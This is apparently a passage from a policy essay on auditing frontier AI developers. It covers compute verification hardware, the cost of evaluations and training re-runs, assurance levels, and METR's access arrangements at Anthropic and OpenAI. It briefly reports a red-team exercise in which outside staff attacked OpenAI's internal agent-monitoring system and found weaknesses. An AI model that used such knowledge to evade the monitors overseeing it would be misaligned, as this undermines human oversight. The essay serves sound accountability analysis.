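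Petrie and Aarne consider evidence of tampering sufficient for checking what chips did in the past. But the enclosure would have to disable the chip before anyone could remove the guarantee processor if the goal is to guarantee that an owner follows a rule in the future. Such an enclosure is harder to build and much harder to accept politically.

### Objections and replies

Any new device could introduce security holes into systems that hold valuable models. Petrie and Aarne reply that a small, open design is easier to check, and that encrypting the links between chips would also protect models from thieves. Cankaya's recorders send out only hashes, which the company can verify. The isolated room is riskier because the verifier controls computers there that handle the company's models and its customers' data. Cankaya acknowledges that a leak of even a few bits could matter. But the room might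 need only three racks of equipment, which are much easier to guard than a whole data centre.

The fear of surveillance is also reasonable, since the same hardware could help a government monitor what people ask AI systems. Gloria Z argues that privacy and oversight are compatible. The software in a TEE could apply safety filters and record how much computing it did, while an auditor checks the code instead of reading conversations. This is a good reply as long as independent people can inspect the code, because a TEE would prove just as reliably that it was running a program that copied every conversation to the police. Cankaya's system has a different privacy problem. The company must keep its customers' traffic for later checks, and hackers or courts might try to get it.

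A state that controlled the mechanism could misuse it, especially if the mechanism could switch chips off. Ansari expects countries that import chips to resist giving the United States that power, and notes that nuclear inspectors can't remotely shut down a country's reactors. Petrie and Aarne propose that any change to the rules require signatures from a set number of parties. If three of five parties had to sign, no single government could impose a change, though three allies could. Petrie and Aarne also consider guaranteeing owners a minimum level of performance that no update could remove, but then nobody could repair a security flaw in that guaranteed version without the owners' cooperation.

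I think leaving out the off switch is the better protection wherever checking past use is enough. A TEE doesn't need the power to stop code in order to report which code started, and Cankaya's recorders don't control the AI chips. The verifier would then have to respond to a violation through sanctions or other political means, as in most arms-control agreements.

Chip companies also worry about lost sales. A chip with a built-in guarantee processor would probably make Chinese regulators even more suspicious than the H20 did. Ansari cites a game-theoretic study which found that overly strict export controls can speed up a rival's own chip development. Gloria Z replies that customers want private AI services, so companies can profit from making their hardware easier to verify. This argument is convincing for TEEs, which already have a market, but much less so for an interlock that enforces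 rules set by foreign governments. Few buyers would choose one unless a treaty required their competitors to use it too.

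## What outside auditors can see and afford

Most audits of frontier AI don't need compute on the same scale as the work they examine, so an auditor doesn't have to be as large as the five hyperscalers that own about 71% of the world's AI compute. An auditor who tests a model through its ordinary interface needs money for usage fees. To study a model's internals, an auditor needs enough chips to run it and the developer's permission to see closely guarded files. Repeating training to check a compute claim can take many chips, depending on how much of the training the auditor repeats.

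### Tests through the interface

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard, a public project that compares AI agents under standard conditions, spent about $40,000 on 21,730 agent runs. These covered nine models and nine benchmarks, according to *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), an article on the model-sharing site Hugging Face. That averages $1.84 per run, or about $490 for each model on each benchmark, but running a single agent through GAIA, a benchmark for general-purpose assistants, cost between $7.80 and $2,829.

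Much of this range comes from the software around the model, which controls how often the agent calls the model and how much text it sends. On a web-browsing benchmark, one agent cost $1,577 and completed 40% of the tasks, while another cost $171 and completed 42%. An auditor can therefore spend much more money without getting a better measurement.

Repeated runs are harder to avoid, because agents that succeed once often fail on another attempt. In one well-known case, an agent's success rate fell from 60% on a single run to 25% when it had to succeed eight times in a row. Repeating the whole leaderboard eight times would cost about $320,000. Researchers can shrink older question-and-answer benchmarks by a factor of 100 or more and still rank the models correctly, but for agent benchmarks the best reduction so far is about 3.5-fold.

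The article concludes that academics, government institutes and journalists now run out of money before they run out of technical ability. The lack of money is a barrier for a university group, but it has little to do with who owns the world's chips. At the article's rate of $2.50 an hour per chip, $320,000 would rent about 15 H100s for a year.

Interface tests reveal almost nothing about compute. They show what a model can do, but not how many chips trained it or whether the company has another model it hasn't mentioned.

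### Looking inside the model

Evaluators use the term "black-box access" for testing a model through its interface. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, a paper for the British defence think tank RUSI, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) distinguish it from two deeper kinds of access. Grey-box access gives a limited view of the model's internal workings, such as the scores it assigns to possible next words. White-box access includes the parameters, the architecture, the training data and the development documents.

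The chips for this work are affordable. A model that takes up one terabyte fits in the memory of 16 H100s, which would cost $40 an hour to rent, or about $350,000 a year. Some studies need more chips, such as those that retrain the model to remove its safeguards, but still far fewer than a frontier cluster has.

The auditor can't buy the model. Hurel and colleagues list seven security risks of letting outsiders in, including theft of the model and stolen passwords. Google supported their project, and developers have an interest in stressing such risks, but the risks are real. METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, had two security incidents in 2026, according to its *Updates* page. Attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, and later probed METR's systems for weaknesses. METR believes they reached no sensitive information.

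An auditor can work on the developer's premises or on its computers. Alternatively, the test can run inside a trusted execution environment, so that the auditor doesn't see the model and the developer doesn't see the test. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the non-profit OpenMined has tried this on H100s with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, though only with small systems not in commercial use.

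### The price of repeating a training run

A training run of 10²⁶ FLOP takes about 70 million H100-hours, assuming 16-bit numbers and 40% of peak speed. Repeating it would cost roughly $120 million to $175 million, depending on the hourly price. The high end uses the Hugging Face article's rate of $2.50 per H100-hour, which dates from April 2026 and is an assumption rather than a quoted price. The low end uses the rate of about $1.70 implied by OpenAI's cloud spending at the end of 2025, which probably reflects the discount for a very large customer.

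| What the auditor repeats | H100-hours | Cost at $1.70 | Cost at $2.50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole run | 70 million | $119 million | $175 million |
| 1% of the run | 700,000 | $1.2 million | $1.75 million |
| 56 segments out of 10,000 | 392,000 | $670,000 | $980,000 |

If the developer trained with 8-bit numbers at the same utilisation, all these costs would halve.

The table includes the third row because a random check's chance of including a false segment depends on how many segments the auditor repeats, not on their share of the run. Suppose the company falsified 8% of the segments in its record. If the record has 1,000 segments, a 1% sample repeats ten of them and has a 57% chance of including a false one. If it has 10,000, a 1% sample repeats a hundred and the chance is above 99.9%. Repeating 56 segments would give a 99% chance.

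Short segments are therefore much better for the auditor, but they require the company to save more checkpoints. Storing 10,000 checkpoints of a one-terabyte model would cost $200,000 at $20 per terabyte, and perhaps several times that, because resuming training requires more than the parameters. That is still small compared with the cost of the run.

To detect undeclared runs, an auditor has to sample records from the whole fleet, not only those of declared runs. For a fleet as large as OpenAI's at the end of 2025, the auditor would need about 1,000 checks to have a 99% chance of finding a hidden run of 10²⁶ FLOP. At $2.50 per H100-hour, those checks would cost about $17.5 million if each record covered 7,000 H100-hours, but $250,000 if each covered 100. Requiring companies to keep records in smaller units could therefore save auditors more than a subsidy for chips would.

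These prices cover only the chips. The auditor also needs engineers who can make the developer's training code run on different machines, and the developer has to allow that code into a building it doesn't fully control. If the auditor instead repeats the work on the developer's own cluster, the chips may be free, but the developer controls the hardware used to check its claims. Independent compute is therefore especially important in this kind of audit.

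### Auditors' budgets and public machines

METR announced in August 2026 that it had raised about $71 million in commitments over six months. Impala's *MODEL EVALUATION AND THREAT RESEARCH INC*, an AI-written profile and so a weak source, puts METR's 2025 operating budget at $8.2 million. Repeating the whole training run at $2.50 an hour would cost 21 times that budget and about two and a half times the new commitments. A 1% sample would cost about a fifth of the 2025 budget, or 2.5% of the new commitments.

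Epoch AI's accounts give a sense of what a research group can spend on chips, though Epoch is not an auditor. Its *Funders* page lists a $600,000 grant for compute in July 2026, enough for 240,000 H100-hours at $2.50 each, or about a third of what a 1% sample would need. The grant came from Coefficient Giving, which gave Epoch about $26 million in 2026, including $2.7 million for the public tracker of data centres. Much of the public evidence on the location of the world's chips therefore depends on a single donor.

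Governments have more compute than these groups, though far less than the hyperscalers, and public machines are large enough to repeat a sample of the run. Isambard-AI, a public research supercomputer at the University of Bristol, has 5,448 Nvidia chips that are each about as fast as an H100. An auditor using the whole machine could repeat 1% of the run in five or six days, but the full run would take about 18 months. The 1% sample would take ten days on 2,800 such chips, the number KAUST planned for Shaheen III. Researchers in many fields share these computers, so an auditor would have to compete for time or have a legal right to it.

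Governments can easily afford to test finished models. The UK's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. Its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release under voluntary agreements with developers. In 2025 the US government refocused the center on national security, including possible back doors in rival countries' AI systems.

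### Who does the testing now

*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a 2026 study, traced every evaluation cited in 75 system cards, the documents developers publish about a new model, to the organisation that carried it out and that organisation's funders. Of 519 evaluations, 68% were internal, which leaves about 166 from outside, or roughly two per system card. These figures give a rough idea of how testing is split between companies and outsiders. If cost were the main obstacle, one would expect outsiders to do most of the cheap tests and companies to do the expensive ones.

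The same few outside evaluators appear in the cards of several developers, and some receive money from developers whose models they help evaluate. A few philanthropic, corporate and government sources provide the funding. The study found that this concentration was significantly greater than would be expected by chance.

The count includes only the evaluations a developer chooses to cite, and a quick benchmark counts as much as a study lasting months. It also doesn't show why outsiders do so little. But a thorough set of interface tests costs less than half a million dollars, so cost is probably not the main reason there are only two outside evaluations per system card. The likelier reason is that outsiders can't test an unreleased model without an invitation.

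### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues propose a scale for how much confidence an audit can give. They call the steps AI Assurance Levels, or AALs. Higher levels give the auditor more access and more time, and they reduce the auditor's reliance on what the company says. The scale also shows where compute records enter:

| Level | Duration | Main evidence about compute | Can it reveal an undisclosed training run? | Rough cost |
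|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | The company's statements about training | No | $300,000–600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Records of how the company allocated compute | No | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Detailed logs with cryptographic proof of their origin | Yes, a major one | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | Signed reports from the hardware and surprise inspections | Yes, even a fairly small one | Several million dollars a year |

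At AAL-1, the auditor tests one system through its interface, sees a few internal documents, and mostly relies on the company's own statements for the rest. Such an audit can find a dangerous ability that standard tests bring out, or an obvious gap in the company's policies.

An AAL-2 auditor can switch off a model's safeguards, repeat some of the company's own tests, read samples of its training logs and interview staff in several departments. This is enough to catch carelessness, or a company that publishes only its most favourable results. The auditor still assumes that the company isn't actively deceiving anyone. The company writes its own compute allocation records, so it could hide a training run by leaving it out of them.

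AAL-3 requires compute accounting. The auditor can examine any part of the company and follows training runs as they happen, and could conclude that no undisclosed run exceeded an agreed size. Somebody other than the company must fund the audit. The remaining risks are that the company has tampered with the monitoring equipment or that somebody altered its chips before delivery. AAL-4 is meant to address these risks through several independent teams, destructive tests on samples of the hardware, and rewards for staff who report unaccounted compute. Brundage and colleagues have agreements between the United States and China in mind here.

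They recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced ones. Writing in January 2026, they thought AAL-3 might be ready in early 2027 and AAL-4 in late 2027 if heavy investment began soon. The AAL-4 date looks much too early, because AAL-4 depends on hardware that can prove what chips did, and the leading designs for such hardware are still simulations and partial prototypes.

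Brundage and colleagues emphasise that the costs are loose guesses, and many of the co-authors work for organisations that carry out or promote this kind of auditing. Still, the guesses would have to be far too low for audits to be expensive relative to what developers spend on compute. At $5 million a year each, high-assurance audits of the five leading developers would cost $25 million a year, while Anthropic alone spent $9.9 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026.

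One of the paper's better arguments is that an auditor who looks only at models can get a misleading impression of a company. The company might have one well-behaved public model and several riskier internal ones, and a report on the public model could be accurate without revealing the others. Compute records can help the auditor notice them. If the known models account for only half of the company's chip time, the auditor knows to ask about the other half.

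### METR's access to Anthropic

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a team equivalent to about two and a half full-time people held about 15 interviews and reviewed internal data. That is roughly half a year's work for one person.

METR's list of the data it saw, quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, includes "training compute in each domain" and test scores for unreleased models. Using these data, METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at about twice the earlier rate, and was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the reason. Nobody could have ruled out that explanation from public chip counts, because the upper end of Epoch AI's interval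 for Anthropic's compute at the end of 2025 is about twice the lower end.

METR did not audit Anthropic's compute. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that METR worked from records and interviews, and that Anthropic could decline individual requests. METR had also planned to check how Anthropic divided its compute between making models more capable and making them safer, but Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped this check midway, before METR had reached any conclusion. AAL-2, the level that Brundage and colleagues want for the leading developers, includes records of how a company allocates its compute, so the study fell short of that level on this point.

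Readers of the published report can check even less. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) opens with a notice that Anthropic could redact any non-public information and removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could speed up other developers.

A committee of the British House of Commons then asked about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, White (2026), Anthropic's head for the UK and Ireland, refused to give the committee the unredacted report or the missing information. White accepted that "this makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called the matter a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

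By then Anthropic had announced, in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026), that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Sizov (2026) describes the terms in a Ukrainian news report. Six METR staff have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk teams. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

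These terms are better than those of the November assessment, which allowed redaction of anything non-public. Their effect on compute records is less clear. Anthropic's announcement lists compute and training information as examples of what the company considers commercially sensitive, and offers to show such information to evaluators instead of publishing it. METR's staff may therefore see a lot of information about compute that they can't share. Outsiders would then get a conclusion, such as "training compute did not grow unusually fast", without the numbers supporting it.

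### Embedded assessors at OpenAI

OpenAI followed in mid-November. Its announcement, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. A delay could matter as much as a redaction if models improve as quickly as METR estimates, because the company may already be using its next model by the time a finding about the previous one appears.

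Each assessor works within a scope agreed with OpenAI, which determines whether they see compute records. That scope can be narrow. In an earlier exercise, one employee of METR and one of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks attacking the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. They found several new weaknesses, but their task did not include counting the company's chips.

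### Whether a dependent auditor is independent

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff, is socially too close to the company and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. Some of the evidence comes from METR, which has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a research centre with some of them. During the November assessment, METR also disclosed that one team member had received a job offer from Anthropic and declined it. A colleague without that conflict reviewed this person's work.

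Money is a smaller problem for METR. It took no payment for the assessment, although Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, wrote in *elizabethbarnes's quick takes* that METR was open to donations from individual employees of AI companies, within limits. According to its fundraising page, METR now rules out donations made by or at the direction of employees of frontier companies, so the policy seems to have tightened.

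Anthropic's standard is that evaluators should not depend on the company financially or operationally. METR's team now works on Anthropic's laptops, in its offices and with its tools, which is hard to reconcile with operational independence.

The company compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. SE Gyges's essay is right to object to this comparison. An examiner's access comes from the law and doesn't depend on the bank's goodwill. METR, by contrast, acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies.

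But METR has contradicted Anthropic in public. According to Brinsa, Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI had sped up its research considerably, though by less than a factor of two. METR read the private version of the report and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its main indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. A reviewer beholden to Anthropic would have had no reason to write that. Still, we can't tell from a good record how the relationship would hold up if METR found something that threatened a major product.

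Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that expertise and repeatable tests matter in an audit as well as access (reported in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). METR's November finding is hard to repeat because the next evaluator would need the same redacted evidence.

Auditors can depend on a company for compute and for permission. These are separate problems, and the first is far cheaper to solve. A foundation or government could pay for all the interface tests an auditor wants, a small cluster to study models, and sampled re-runs, which would cost a million or two. But money could not have restored the check that Anthropic dropped, because that check required the company's permission.

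### Legal powers

A law could make access harder to withdraw. Anthropic and other companies have signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, pledging to work with independent outside auditors or evaluators, but under a pledge, the company still decides what the auditor sees. The EU AI Act goes further by letting the Commission demand a model's compute figures and appoint its own experts, though the public would still depend on the Commission's summary of what they found.

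Mowshowitz wants Congress to subpoena Anthropic, a suggestion he credits to the journalist Kelsey Piper. A subpoena could get legislators the evidence that the Commons committee failed to get by letter. It would be a poor substitute for an audit, though, because legislators would have no way to test whether the company's documents were complete.

Brundage and colleagues would rather regulate the auditors. They propose a body modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, with government-approved standards and the power to revoke an auditor's accreditation. They also want cooling-off periods for auditors moving to or from AI companies, and they want governments to require audits of the AI systems they buy. Financial auditing is an encouraging precedent because investors mostly trust the audits even though companies choose and pay their own auditors. Investors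 trust them partly because audits are compulsory and a negligent auditor can lose its licence. Frontier AI auditing has few such rules so far.

### What few owners mean for an auditor

Because the industry is concentrated, an auditor that rents chips may find that its supplier is the company it is examining, or that company's main investor or landlord. It can avoid this by renting from a smaller cloud provider, since 700,000 H100-hours is only about 1,000 chips for a month. The small number of developers is a bigger problem. An accountant who loses one client has thousands of other potential clients, but an evaluator that falls out with two or three AI companies may have no frontier models left to evaluate.

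Concentration also makes the work easier in one respect. OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their chips, so the cloud owners have records of how many they used and for how long. An auditor could ask the cloud owners to confirm these figures directly, much as a financial auditor writes to a client's bank instead of relying on the client's copy of a statement. Outsiders did a crude version of this with public accounts when they matched Anthropic's short-term compute costs to SpaceX's revenue. With invoices from a dozen suppliers, an auditor could establish a developer's total chip-hours using almost no compute.

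Cloud owners would have to agree to share their records or be compelled to, because their contracts presumably protect such information. The records wouldn't show what the tenant ran, but they would give the auditor an independent total, which workload accounting needs before it can begin.

The method works less well for Google DeepMind and Meta's laboratory, which mostly use chips that their parent companies own. An internal transfer of chips leaves no invoice for anyone else to confirm. An auditor could ask Broadcom or Nvidia how many chips they delivered to the parent company, but would need access inside the parent company to learn what share the laboratory used.
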